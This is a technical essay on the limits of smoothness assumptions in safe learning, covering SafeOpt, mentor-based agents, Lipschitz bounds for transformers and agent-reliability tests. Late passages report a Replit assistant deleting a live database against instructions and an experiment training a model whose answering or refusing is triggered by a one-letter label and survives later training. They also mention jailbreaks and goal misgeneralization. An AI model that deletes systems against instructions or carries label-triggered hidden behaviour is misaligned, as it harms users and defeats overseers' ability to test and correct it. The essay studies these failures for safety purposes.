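Simulators can also hide the problem by making contact too soft. Even at the stiffest setting, which was close to the default of the widely used simulator MuJoCo, the die sank about 12 mm into the ground, while real objects often deform too little to see. A smoothness constant that holds in such a simulator may be far too low for a real robot.

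In some cases, the better embedding that Plaut and colleagues have in mind comes from physics. *ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) trains networks to learn the *signed distance* between two bodies, which is positive while they are apart, zero when they touch and negative if they overlap. This distance changes smoothly as the bodies move, even though their velocities jump when it reaches zero. The method combines it with physical principles of contact, such as the rule that bodies push on each other only when they touch. After training on 60 seconds of real-world data, the method predicted realistic impacts, including ones in which friction makes objects stick in place.

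SafeOpt can use a similar approach. It requires a smooth function f, but the risk can still jump from 0 to 1 where f falls below the threshold h. For example, a drone may be certain to crash if it touches a wall but perfectly safe a centimetre away. If f is the distance to the wall, it changes by at most one centimetre for each centimetre the drone moves, so a Lipschitz constant of L = 1 is correct even though the risk jumps.

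This is a much better answer to the embedding objection than saying that a suitable embedding exists, because the designer names a measurable quantity that changes smoothly and knows the value at which danger begins. Both are often available for collisions, floods and overheating. The equivalent is less clear for a wrong diagnosis or a dangerous line of code, where changing one character can reverse the meaning.

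### Facts that the embedding leaves out

Two situations can also have the same embedding but different risks if the embedding omits a relevant fact. A smaller familiarity limit can't fix this, because the distance between the two situations is already zero. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent observes everything relevant, which they call a limiting assumption.

The damage depends on what the mentor can see. Suppose an agent sees only X-rays, while the mentor also sees medical histories. Ignoring a certain kind of spot has a risk of 0.001 for most patients who have it, but 0.2 for the 5 percent whose medical history makes it more dangerous. Further tests have a risk of 0.001 for everyone. The mentor orders tests for the 5 percent and ignores the spot in the others. Two patients with identical X-rays can therefore get different answers, so the mentor's policy is no longer a function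 of what the agent sees.

If the agent learns the most common answer, it ignores the spot in all of these patients. Among 1,000 of them, it causes about ten more deaths than the mentor on average. The extra deaths grow in proportion to the number of patients, so the guarantee fails.

If the mentor also sees only the X-rays, the problem disappears, at least in the mathematics. The risk of ignoring a spot is then the average over both groups, about 1.1 percent. Since this is higher than the risk of further tests, a sensible mentor orders tests for everyone, and the agent can learn to do the same. Withholding the patients' histories from the mentor leads to many more tests, but it lets the agent copy the mentor safely. If the histories are available, it is better to give them to the agent too.

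Hidden facts are especially dangerous when their frequency changes. For example, a command that deletes a database is harmless on a test copy but ruinous on the live system, and the text on the screen may be identical. If the agent asked its questions while working on test copies, it remembers many cases in which the mentor approved the command. When the agent moves to the live system, the situation looks familiar, so it doesn't ask the mentor, who would have refused because the mentor knows which system it is.

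Contradictory answers can reveal that the agent is missing information. In the X-ray example, the mentor would order tests for about five patients in 100 random queries about this kind of spot. A designer who sees different answers for identical images knows that the mentor is either using information the agent doesn't have or being inconsistent.

But a rare hidden fact is much harder to detect. If it is present in one round out of 100,000, 10,000 random queries have only about a 10 percent chance of including it even once. Over a million rounds, the fact is present in about ten, and the agent will probably act in all of those without asking.

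## Can the smoothness constant be learned from data?

Even with a suitable distance, a designer still has to quantify the smoothness. SafeOpt needs upper limits on the Lipschitz constant L, the norm B or both before its first trial. A finite set of readings can't supply these limits, because it only shows that L and B are at least a certain size. Estimating the limits from readings is also circular, because the agent needs them to determine which readings it can take safely.

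### A spike between the readings

Suppose an agent measures the risk without error at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and every reading is 0. The steepest slope between any two readings is 0, so L could be 0, but it could also be 20. In that case, the risk could climb from 0 to 1 over the 0.05 between a reading and the middle of a gap, then fall back to 0 by the next reading. An option in the middle of that gap would be certain to cause a catastrophe.

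If the designer knew that L was at most 2, they could conclude that the risk never exceeds 0.1 anywhere in a gap. But they can't learn this from the readings, which fit L = 2, L = 20 and L = 2,000 equally well. With more readings, any hidden spike would have to be narrower and steeper, but it could never be ruled out.

| Distance between readings | Highest hidden risk if L is known to be 2 | Smallest L that allows a hidden risk of 1 |
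|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 2,000 |

*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that nobody can estimate an upper bound on L without sampling every possible input, because L is the steepest slope anywhere in the space. Noisy data can still give a lower bound. For example, suppose the measured risk is 0.2 at one input and 0.5 at another input 0.1 away, and each measurement is off by at most 0.05. The true risk then rises by at least 0.2 between the two inputs, so L is at least 2.

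The paper suggests using such a lower bound as an estimate of L and reducing its confidence level, which makes the estimate larger and more likely to exceed the true L. This adjustment deals with noise in the readings but not with a spike where nobody took a reading.

### The smallest norm that fits

The same problem arises for B. The true function passes through all exact readings, so its norm is at least that of the smallest-norm function that fits them. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, describe how the two norms are related:

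‖f‖² = ‖fit‖² + ‖f − fit‖²

The agent can calculate the first term on the right. The second term is the norm of a function that is zero at every point where the agent took a reading, so the readings contain no information about its size.

Additional exact readings can raise the lower bound on B but never reduce it. In the earlier case with the Gaussian kernel and ℓ = 0.5, adding a reading of −1 at a distance of 0.25 from a reading of 1 raises the bound from 1 to 4.1. In the example with eleven readings of 0, the smallest-norm fit is the zero function, so the bound is 0.

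The norm needed for a spike to 1 in the middle of a gap depends on the length scale. With the longer length scale, it is at least 141 if we count only the nearest reading on each side, and about 5,400 if we count the nearest two on each side. A designer might dismiss the spike because these numbers are so large, but with ℓ = 0.05 a norm of about 1.7 is enough. Eleven readings of 0 are consistent with both length scales, so they give no reason to prefer the longer one.

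### What estimators assume instead

Methods that produce an upper limit on L or B add an assumption about what happens between the readings. The simplest method multiplies the steepest observed slope by a factor greater than 1. This works if the readings are dense enough to capture a stretch where the slope is close to its maximum. In the example, the steepest observed slope is 0, so multiplying it still gives 0.

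*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) calculates how many readings this takes. If the inputs are drawn uniformly at random, the chance that the estimate falls short by more than a margin set by δ is at most

3 · exp(−κ · N · δ^(2n−1))

for N readings in n dimensions, where κ is a constant that depends on n. Halving δ without raising this limit takes twice as many readings in one dimension, eight times as many in two, and about 520,000 times as many in ten. Uniform sampling also means that the agent tries options everywhere, including the dangerous ones.

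Another option is to assume a limit on the second derivative, which measures how quickly the slope changes. Suppose its size never exceeds 100. Because risk can't be negative, each reading of exactly 0 is a minimum, where the slope must also be 0. In a gap of 0.1 between two such readings, the slope can reach at most 2.5 before it has to decrease so that the risk returns to 0 at the next reading, and the risk never exceeds about 0.06. A spike to 1 would need a second derivative of at least 1,600. This argument is sound, but the designer has to know the limit on the second derivative, and the readings can't provide an upper bound on that either.

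Wenzel and his co-authors estimate the norm by extrapolating the growth of its lower bound. They fit the function on increasingly dense grids and calculate the norm of each fit. For a grid of spacing h, they model the squared norm as c − c′ · h^β, choose c, c′ and β to match the observed growth, and use √c as the estimate of the norm. Their theorem justifies this form for kernels of limited smoothness, such as the Matérn kernels, if the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. They also present a more cautious version intended to give an upper bound.

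When these conditions held, the estimates were close to the exact norms in tests on six functions of one variable, with up to 513 readings each. For a sine wave with a true norm of 64.69, the first version gave 64.73 and the second 65.03. Wenzel and colleagues write that the second version always gave an upper bound, but their table lists an estimate of 4.49873 for the same sine wave with a rougher kernel, where the true norm is 4.49880. The shortfall is negligible in practice, but it confirms their remark that the method is partly heuristic for any finite number of readings.

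They also applied the first version to a controller for a chemical reactor. The estimated norm was about 46, and the resulting error bars held at all 10,000 points they checked. Engineers can run the controller's calculation on a computer as often as they like, so no reading was noisy or dangerous, and in such cases there is no circularity. An agent that has to test options in the real world lacks these advantages, and Wenzel and colleagues list noisy or restricted readings as future work. Their grids also limit the method to a few dimensions. In the example with the hidden spike, every fit has norm 0, so the extrapolated norm is also 0.

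### Readings from the safe side

An agent that explores safely can't spread its readings evenly. It takes them where the risk is low, and those readings may provide little information about how steeply the risk changes elsewhere.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, expect behaviour to be least smooth in unsafe areas. In their example, a system's distance from its resting point is multiplied by a number *a* at each step. If *a* is 0.9999, the distance slowly shrinks, to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after 100,000 steps, but if *a* is 1.0001, it grows without limit and is about 22,000 times its starting value by then. An agent that tried only values of *a* well below 1 would always see distances close to 0, with no sign of the steep rise above 1.

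Fiedler and colleagues therefore reject estimates of L as a basis for strict safety. They cite a 2023 overview of such estimators by Huang and others, which also covers how many samples they need, but object that every sample would already have to be safe.

Tokmak and his co-authors are more optimistic. Since the agent never enters the unsafe areas, it doesn't need a norm that covers them. They let the agent use separate, smaller norms for small regions around the options it has tried, so a steep drop far away doesn't make it needlessly cautious. But the agent explores by moving outward, so each region has to include some untried options, and the local norm has to be correct for those too.

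### What happens when the constants are wrong

Fiedler and colleagues report that, to the best of their knowledge, every existing implementation of SafeOpt had used a rule of thumb to set β, the factor that scales the error bars, often fixing it at 2, 3 or 4.

They first tested whether error bars with β = 2 contain the true function. They generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings for each. On average, the error bars missed the function somewhere in 27 percent of the data sets, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions. All the readings came from between 0 and 1, but the check covered −2 to 2, so many of the failures may have occurred where the agent had no data.

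They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. The true norm was again 10. For methods that use a failure chance δ, they set it at 1 percent, except in the first row. The table also includes LoSBO, whose safety depends on L instead of B. Performance is how far the final option's value had moved from the safety threshold towards the best possible value.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
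|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.90% |

The average in the second row is misleading because the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function. A designer who assumed a quarter of the true norm would see unsafe runs in 0.86 percent of cases overall, within the permitted 1 percent, but the rate for one function was 13 percent. A designer usually has only one function and can't tell whether it is one of the difficult ones.

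Assuming a very large norm as a precaution can also keep the agent from getting started. Even with the correct value, the agent failed to start in 30 percent of runs, and with twice that value it failed in 68 percent. Fiedler and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as a cautious guess, since no one knows how to translate ordinary engineering knowledge into a number for B.

A wrong length scale can be just as harmful. When the assumed length scale was four times too long, the reported rate of unsafe runs was 12.57 percent across all cases and 9.43 percent (943 out of 10,000) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because an average can't exceed the worst case. Using the wrong type of kernel with the correct length scale made little difference to performance.

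LoSBO did best in every column, but Fiedler and colleagues gave it a valid L. They calculated the steepest slope of each test function on a fine grid and added 10 percent, which is possible only if one already knows the function. The experiment shows what an agent can achieve with a valid L, not what happens if L is wrong. Suppose the designer assumes L = 2 and the true L is 4. If the safety value at one option is at least 0.6 and the threshold is 0, LoSBO certifies everything up to 0.3 away, where the true safety value could be as low as −0.6.

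Their argument for L is that people can judge it more easily. L limits a rate of change, and an engineer may know how quickly a temperature or a distance can change. This is a good reason to prefer L when the number comes from physics, as it does for the distance between a drone and a wall. The argument is weaker when nobody knows the mechanism behind the risk.

Later work has not resolved the problem. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as they depend on a norm bound. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still assumes a known norm. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a review from September 2026, notes that finding an upper bound on L isn't trivial either.

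### Estimating the norm from random functions

Tokmak and his co-authors try to replace the guess for B with a number calculated from data. An earlier algorithm, *PACSBO* (2024), had the same aim, but its guarantee covered only the norm estimate and not the safety of the resulting trials. The 2025 version works as follows in each round:

1. The agent generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far, allowing for noise, and calculates the norm of each.
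2. It sorts the norms and discards some of the largest, so that a few extreme functions don't determine the result.
3. It uses the largest remaining norm as B. A neural network trained to predict norms supplies a minimum value, as an extra precaution.

The proof treats the true function's norm as one more draw from the same distribution as the 1,000 random ones. If 50 of 1,000 draws lie above some value, the next one probably won't. With the settings in the experiments, the agent can discard about 78 norms and, with 99 percent confidence, the true norm still has at most a 10 percent chance of exceeding B.

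In a test on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, the method underestimated the norm only twice. Tokmak and colleagues also compared it with SafeOpt on a function whose norm was 5. SafeOpt was safe but didn't find the best option in the available time when the assumed norm was 25, and it tried unsafe options when the assumed norm was 1. Their algorithm stayed safe and found the best option. It was also safe in six simulated robot and game tasks. In one of these, SafeOpt with a small assumed norm crashed a lunar lander. Their algorithm was safe as well in 30 trials on a real pendulum that a motor has to keep upright.

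These are good results for a practical method, but a catastrophe guarantee needs much smaller failure probabilities. With a 10 percent chance that the norm is too small and a 1 percent chance that the error bars fail for other reasons, the theorem guarantees only about an 89 percent chance of a safe run. To reduce the 10 percent chance to one in a million, the agent would need at least 6.6 million random functions in each round.

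Computing power might solve that, but it can't justify the assumption that the true norm comes from the same distribution as the random ones. The 200 test functions were also random sums of bumps, so the test mainly confirms that the method works when the assumption is roughly true. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The true function is fixed, nobody has access to the process that produced it, and choosing how to generate the random functions amounts to choosing a prior. The failure probability is therefore an average over that prior, as it is for the narrower error bars of a Gaussian process. Generating more random functions, even 6.6 million, can't account for narrow spikes if the designer's process never produces them.

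In a successor paper, *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) no longer use the norm. They again generate random functions that fit the readings, but take the lowest and highest values among these functions at each option as the error bar. If the true function is one more draw from the same source, it probably lies within these limits everywhere.

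This approach can handle jumps, which a norm bound under the usual kernels excludes, if the designer generates random functions that contain them. In an example with 1,000 options, the standard theory required 21,338 random functions for error bars that hold with 90 percent probability. Only a few of the functions determine the limits, and a version that takes this into account reduced the computation to 674 functions, or 1,877 including earlier attempts. In 20 trials on the pendulum, none of them unsafe, the method improved two of the controller's settings.

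However, the new guarantee covers each round separately. If each round may fail with a probability of 10 percent, the probabilities for 20 rounds add up to 200 percent, so the theorem gives no useful limit for the whole experiment. Keeping the total to 1 percent would require 0.05 percent per round. The 2026 paper leaves open how well the method works if the random functions don't resemble the true one.

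### Why error bars can't adapt to unknown smoothness

Call error bars *honest* if they contain the true function with at least the stated probability for every function that the designer considers possible. In general, a method that starts with wide error bars and narrows them when the readings look smooth can't keep them honest unless the designer excludes some of the rough functions in advance.

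The proof compares two worlds, one where the risk is 0 everywhere and one where it is 0 except for a small bump. Let η be the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any set of possible readings. If the error bars contain the top of the bump with probability at least 1 − δ in the second world, they must also reach that height with probability at least 1 − δ − η in the first, even though the risk there is 0.

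Suppose the agent takes 1,000 evenly spaced readings between 0 and 1, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1, and L may be as large as 20. A bump 0.042 high and 0.004 wide affects only about five readings, and η is about 0.21. Honest 99 percent error bars must therefore reach up to 0.042 with at least 78 percent probability, even in the flat world. This is true at every reading, because the bump could be at any of them. If the designer knew that L was at most 0.1, the same calculation would give a height of only 0.007. The agent can't reduce 0.042 to 0.007 because its readings look flat, since they would look almost as flat with the bump.

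Both figures fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of readings, so reducing them tenfold takes a thousand times as many readings.

Designers can escape this limit by assuming that a function can't look smoother at the scale of the readings than it is at finer scales. Any steep stretch would then leave signs in the readings that the agent could detect. The extrapolation by Wenzel and colleagues needs a similar assumption, since the growth they observe on coarse grids has to continue on finer ones. This is reasonable for many physical quantities, but it rules out an isolated cliff edge in otherwise flat surroundings.

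### Learning L when errors are affordable

The smoothness constant is easier to learn for agents that can tolerate mistakes. *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (2011) studies agents that repeatedly choose from a continuous range of options to earn rewards. Such an agent can first try options across the whole range to estimate how sharply the reward changes, then use that estimate for its later choices.

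If the agent spends 1,000 of a million rounds this way and loses at most 1 in each, these rounds add at most 0.001 to its average loss per round. The estimate still isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound, but if it is too low, the agent loses some reward and can correct the estimate later.

None of this applies to catastrophes. If 1 percent of the options are lethal, an agent that tries 1,000 options at random has about a 0.004 percent chance of avoiding them all. Learning L first is therefore useful only where trials do no lasting harm, such as in a simulator or in a calculation like the reactor controller. Even then, the learned value of L may not hold in the real world if the simulator makes contact too soft.

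### An agent that never uses L

The mentor-based algorithm of Plaut and colleagues does not need to estimate L, because its familiarity limit ε depends only on the planned number of rounds T and the number of dimensions n. For any L, a large enough T makes ε so small that each mistake is almost harmless.

This is an advantage over SafeOpt, which loses its guarantee if its value of L is too small. The agent here uses no value of L, so a wrong value can't undermine the guarantee. But L is still a factor in the damage bound, so a designer who doesn't know L can't calculate the bound for any particular run. In the earlier example with two dimensions and a policy class of Littlestone dimension 3, the bound is about 3 · L · T^(−1/6).

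| True L | Damage bound, T = 10^6 | Damage bound, T = 10^12 | Rounds needed for a bound of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 7 × 10^14 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.6 | 5 × 10^22 |
| 100 | 30 | 3 | 7 × 10^26 |

The designer can compute every row of this table but doesn't know which one applies. If L is 20, as in the example with the hidden spike, the bound gives no information about a run of a million rounds.

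The theorem fixes the world, and with it L, before T grows. For each such world, the damage vanishes in the limit. But for any given T, some worlds have an L so large that the bound is useless, and the theorem can't rule out that the agent is in one of them.

This agent can learn even less about L from its data than SafeOpt can from its readings, because it never sees a safety probability. Any set of mentor answers is consistent with a world in which every action is perfectly safe and L could be 0, so the answers don't provide even a lower bound on L. They are also consistent with worlds in which copying an answer from slightly too far away is fatal.

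A designer who suspects that L is around 20 could make ε 20 times smaller, but this has the same drawback as changing the units. In two dimensions, it raises the limit on familiarity queries 400-fold, to 48 million, even though the run lasts only a million rounds.

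## Do neural networks act alike in similar situations?

The smoothness assumptions so far describe the world. They imply that an action carries nearly the same risk in two similar situations, but not that a neural network would take the same action in both. Braking 40 metres from a junction may be almost exactly as safe as braking at 40.1 metres, yet a network might brake at one distance and speed up at the other.

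Developers can rely on tests only if the world has *smooth risk* and the network has a *smooth policy*. They can test a network in only some of the situations it will meet, and a good result in one situation is evidence about a similar one only if the network acts similarly there.

### The risk of a network's own choices

Let ρ(x, a) be the chance that action a causes a catastrophe in situation x, and let π(x) be the action the network takes there. Suppose the action is a number, such as a steering angle. Three constants then matter:

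- L_x is the most that the risk of a fixed action changes per unit of distance between situations.
- L_a is the most that the risk in a fixed situation changes per unit of change in the action.
- L_π is the most that the network's action changes per unit of distance between situations.

To compare the network's risk in two situations x and x′ a distance d apart, one can change the situation while keeping the action fixed, and then change the action:

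|ρ(x, π(x)) − ρ(x′, π(x′))| ≤ |ρ(x, π(x)) − ρ(x′, π(x))| + |ρ(x′, π(x)) − ρ(x′, π(x′))| ≤ L_x · d + L_a · L_π · d

The network's own risk is therefore Lipschitz with a constant of at most L_x + L_a · L_π.

Suppose a car's position in its lane is the only thing that varies, with L_x = 0.01 per metre and L_a = 0.005 per degree of steering. If the network changes its steering by at most 4 degrees per metre (L_π = 4), the crash risk under its control changes by at most 0.03 per metre. If L_π is 1,000, the risk can change by up to 5.01 per metre. A test that finds no risk at one position then cannot rule out a certain crash 20 cm away, even though L_x and L_a are unchanged.

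A small L_π isn't always safer. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road, and the car has to steer at least 5 degrees left or right to miss it. A network that steers 10 degrees left on one side of the lane and 10 degrees right on the other can switch abruptly in the middle and always miss the obstacle. If its steering changes continuously across the lane, it has to pass through every angle in between. With L_π = 100 degrees per metre, the car hits the obstacle from a strip of positions at least 10 cm wide.

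### Choosing from a list of actions

Many networks score each action in a finite list and take the one with the highest score. If braking scores 2.001 and driving on scores 2.000, a tiny change in the input can reverse the order. The action then jumps even though both scores change smoothly, so no finite L_π exists.

Limiting how fast the scores change still gives some stability. If each score changes by at most K per unit of distance, the gap between two scores changes by at most 2K per unit, so a gap of g can't close within a distance of g/(2K). With K = 10, a gap of 2 keeps the action the same within a distance of 0.1, and a gap of 0.001 keeps it the same only within 0.00005.

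Language models usually draw their output at random instead, with higher probabilities for higher scores. A setting called the temperature determines how strongly the scores matter. For two actions, the probability of each changes by at most 1/(4 · temperature) per unit of gap. Since risks lie between 0 and 1, the network's own risk has a Lipschitz constant of at most

L_x + K / (2 · temperature)

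With K = 10 and a temperature of 1, the limit is L_x + 5. It grows without bound as the temperature approaches 0. Randomness smooths the risk by spreading it out, so the network takes the worse action half the time where two scores are equal.

### What the mentor theorem needs

Plaut and colleagues' guarantee doesn't require a smooth policy. It limits the harm from each mistake instead of preventing mistakes, so even an erratic proposal does little harm if it passes the familiarity test.

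However, the theorem also needs a limit on the number of wrong proposals, which comes from the Littlestone dimension of the policy class. For a network with millions of weights, that dimension may be in the millions. In the earlier example with two-dimensional situations and a million rounds, increasing the Littlestone dimension from 3 to 3 million raises the damage bound from 0.3 to 300,000. A real network might still make few mistakes, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

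If an agent acts without a familiarity test, any guarantee for it has to come from the network itself, so the network's Lipschitz constant matters.

### How steep are neural networks?

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. If one layer increases distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 4, the two together increase them by at most 12. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) use this rule in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* to bound how much a plain network can increase distances. They find the most that each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, then multiply these factors together.

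The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is often far higher than the network's true constant, because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With 50 such pairs, the true constant is still 1 and the product is about 10^30. Calculating the exact constant is NP-hard even for plain networks, so no known method does it efficiently for large ones.

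In a transformer, the standard design for language models, *self-attention* computes the output for each piece of text, or token, as a weighted average over all tokens. The weights depend on products of the tokens' numerical representations. Kim and colleagues proved that the standard version of self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if the numbers in those representations can be arbitrarily large.

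An example with three tokens, each a single number, shows why. If the first number is 0, the layer gives all three tokens equal weight. Increasing it slightly shifts weight towards the largest number, which changes the output more when the other two numbers are further apart. In the simplest case, the output for the first token changes at a rate of 1 if the other two numbers are 1 and −1, 67 if they are 10 and −10, and 6,667 if they are 100 and −100.

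Restricting the inputs to a bounded range makes the constant finite, but its value then depends on that range. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that the steepness around a given input grows no faster than √n for a text of n tokens. On real text in two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, the measured growth was closer to n^(1/4). At that rate, going from 100 to 10,000 tokens makes a self-attention layer about 3 times as steep, while the bound allows 10 times. The same models reached √n growth on inputs constructed to produce it, so measurements on ordinary text don't show how steep they can be.

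### Transformers with an enforced limit

Designers can also enforce a limit during training. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) restricted the size of every weight matrix after each training step and rescaled the products in self-attention. An ordinary transformer adds each block's output to its input, so a block with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can double the bound, and 24 such blocks can raise it to about 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues used a weighted average of the input and output instead.

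The table gives the Lipschitz bound and the share of tokens that each network predicted correctly. The two kinds of text are not comparable.

| Training text | Adjustable weights | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | about 2 million | below 2 | 60% |
| Internet text | 145 million | 10 | 21.2% |
| Internet text | 145 million | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| Internet text | 145 million | 10^264 | 39.5% |
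| Internet text, ordinary transformer | 145 million | none | 39.4% |

The small network shows that a transformer can be useful under a tight limit. But on internet text, a limit of 10 reduced accuracy by almost half. The network that matched the ordinary transformer was trained on four times as much text, and its bound of 10^264 has no practical value for safety because, in the composed formula, it allows the risk to go from 0 to 1 over a distance too small to measure.

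That network's true constant may be much lower. On a sample of 393,000 tokens, the largest number inside it was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that their network operates far from the worst case. The result is encouraging for everyday behaviour, but a sample can't give an upper limit on steepness, just as eleven readings of zero can't rule out a spike between them.

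Worst cases matter because people can search for them. In the early 2010s, researchers discovered *adversarial examples*, images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Lipschitz limits became one of the standard defences. Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers that were each right on only about 45 percent of unaltered images. The classifier with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 took larger changes to fool than the one with a bound of 7,618.8, and its accuracy fell more gradually as the changes grew.

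In language models, the closest equivalent is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut treats jailbreaks as cases where safe behaviour fails to carry over to unfamiliar inputs. He sees the same failure in many accidents that involve no attacker.

### Smoothing any network with noise

Randomized smoothing gives a useful limit without retraining the network. The agent adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to each number in its input before the network chooses an action. Two inputs a distance d apart then produce noisy inputs whose distributions differ by at most 0.4 · d/s in total variation distance. The network can't increase this difference, however steep it is, so the probabilities of its actions differ by no more than that either. The agent's own risk is then Lipschitz with a constant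 of at most

L_x + 0.4/s

With L_x = 0.01 per metre and s = 0.2 metres, the bound is about 2 per metre. If the agent's risk is zero at one position, it is at most 0.01 at a position 5 mm away, even if the underlying network has a bound of 10^264.

The noise also obscures details of the input. It typically moves the input by about s in one dimension, but by about 100 times s in 10,000 dimensions. In this example, that is 20 metres, which may erase the difference between a safe and a dangerous situation. The agent's behaviour is then smooth but often wrong. Training the network on noisy inputs can reduce the number of errors, but it cannot restore information that the noise has removed.

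### Rewording a task

Adding "not" to a command changes its tokens only slightly but reverses its meaning, and two commands with the same meaning may share no words. So a Lipschitz constant measured on tokens doesn't determine whether an agent treats equivalent requests alike.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. They used only the 26 τ-bench tasks that earlier reviewers had confirmed to be free of errors.

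For each task, they generated five rewordings that kept all the information but imitated hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. They also changed the format, but not the content, of the agent's environment. For example, a database might return "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", or call a field "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number". The score for each kind of change is the agent's success rate after the change divided by its original success rate, capped at 1.

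Most models scored close to 1 when only the format changed. The effect of rewording varied widely between models. Most of the leading models lost little on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request leads to only a few valid steps, however the customer phrases it. A slightly different reading of an open question can lead an agent to run a different web search, and the error grows with each further step.

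The score can also miss changes in behaviour. If an agent solves one half of the tasks in their original wording and only the other half after rewording, its success rate stays at 50%, so it scores a perfect 1 even though every outcome has changed.

Agents got inconsistent results even when they repeated the same task. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one with four successes out of five scores 0.36, and one with three scores 0.04. Consistency was low for all models, even though the researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, which should produce the same output every time. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in parallel computation. A Lipschitz function can't give two different results for the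 same input, so the deployed system isn't strictly a function of its input.

The newest models were modestly less sensitive to rewording, and they committed far fewer rule violations in the airline tasks, such as refunding the wrong amount. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't. But overall reliability improved only slightly in two years, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

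These scores mostly measure whether an agent completes its task, and most failures are harmless. The tests are also too small to provide much information about catastrophes. Running all the GAIA tasks five times gives 825 runs. Even if those runs were independent and none contained a catastrophe, the true rate could still be 0.36 percent, or about 3,600 catastrophes in a million tasks. Rabanser and colleagues were motivated partly by an incident in which a coding assistant by the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They propose testing whether an agent still obeys such a prohibition when someone rephrases the instructions.

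### One letter apart

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model that answers or refuses depending on a single letter in the prompt. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each multiple-choice science question, using the same questions under both labels.

Barzdukas and colleagues then trained a small model on 1,500 examples to imitate two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the opposite. After this training, the model played each character about half the time. They next used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only under label A. Accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent under A and fell from 40 percent to zero under B.

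The model still had the ability to answer questions under B. Only Alice earned rewards under A, so training made the model play Alice every time, and Alice refuses under B. When Barzdukas and colleagues rewarded answers under B instead, the model played Bob and accuracy under A collapsed. They got the same pattern with three other models, the largest with 27 billion weights.

In another version, the labels were years, and the characters differed in the last year they would answer questions about. The model at first mostly refused questions labelled later than 2024. Training on questions labelled 2025 and then 2026 taught it to answer those, but its accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero. Developers who keep correcting a model's recent mistakes could therefore see good results every time and still learn nothing about how it will behave the following year.

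The correct answer never depends on the label in these experiments, so the world is perfectly smooth, but the policy changes as abruptly as possible when the label does. Barzdukas and colleagues stress that their setup is artificial, because they deliberately trained the characters into the model. The experiments show that such behaviour can survive successful training, but not that it arises on its own.

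An agent can also fail by acting the same way in situations that call for different actions. In a 2022 experiment that Plaut recounts, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95 percent of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and continued to the right-hand wall. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization* because the agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

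Moving the coin hardly changed the agent's behaviour, as expected of a smooth policy, but the agent should have behaved differently once the coin moved. In follow-up work, Plaut's collaborators let the agent hand control to a mentor when it was unsure, with moderate success at best.

### Training that changes behaviour elsewhere

The mentor-based algorithm stores new answers without changing the old ones, so familiar situations stay familiar. A neural network, however, uses the same weights in every situation, and learning from one example changes them all slightly.

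A short calculation shows how far the effects can reach. Let f(x) be the network's output for input x, and let ∇f(x) be the list of rates at which that output changes with each weight. Suppose the output for a training example x₀ is too high by e. An ordinary training step with step size η changes the output for any other input x by approximately

−η · e · ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x₀)⟩

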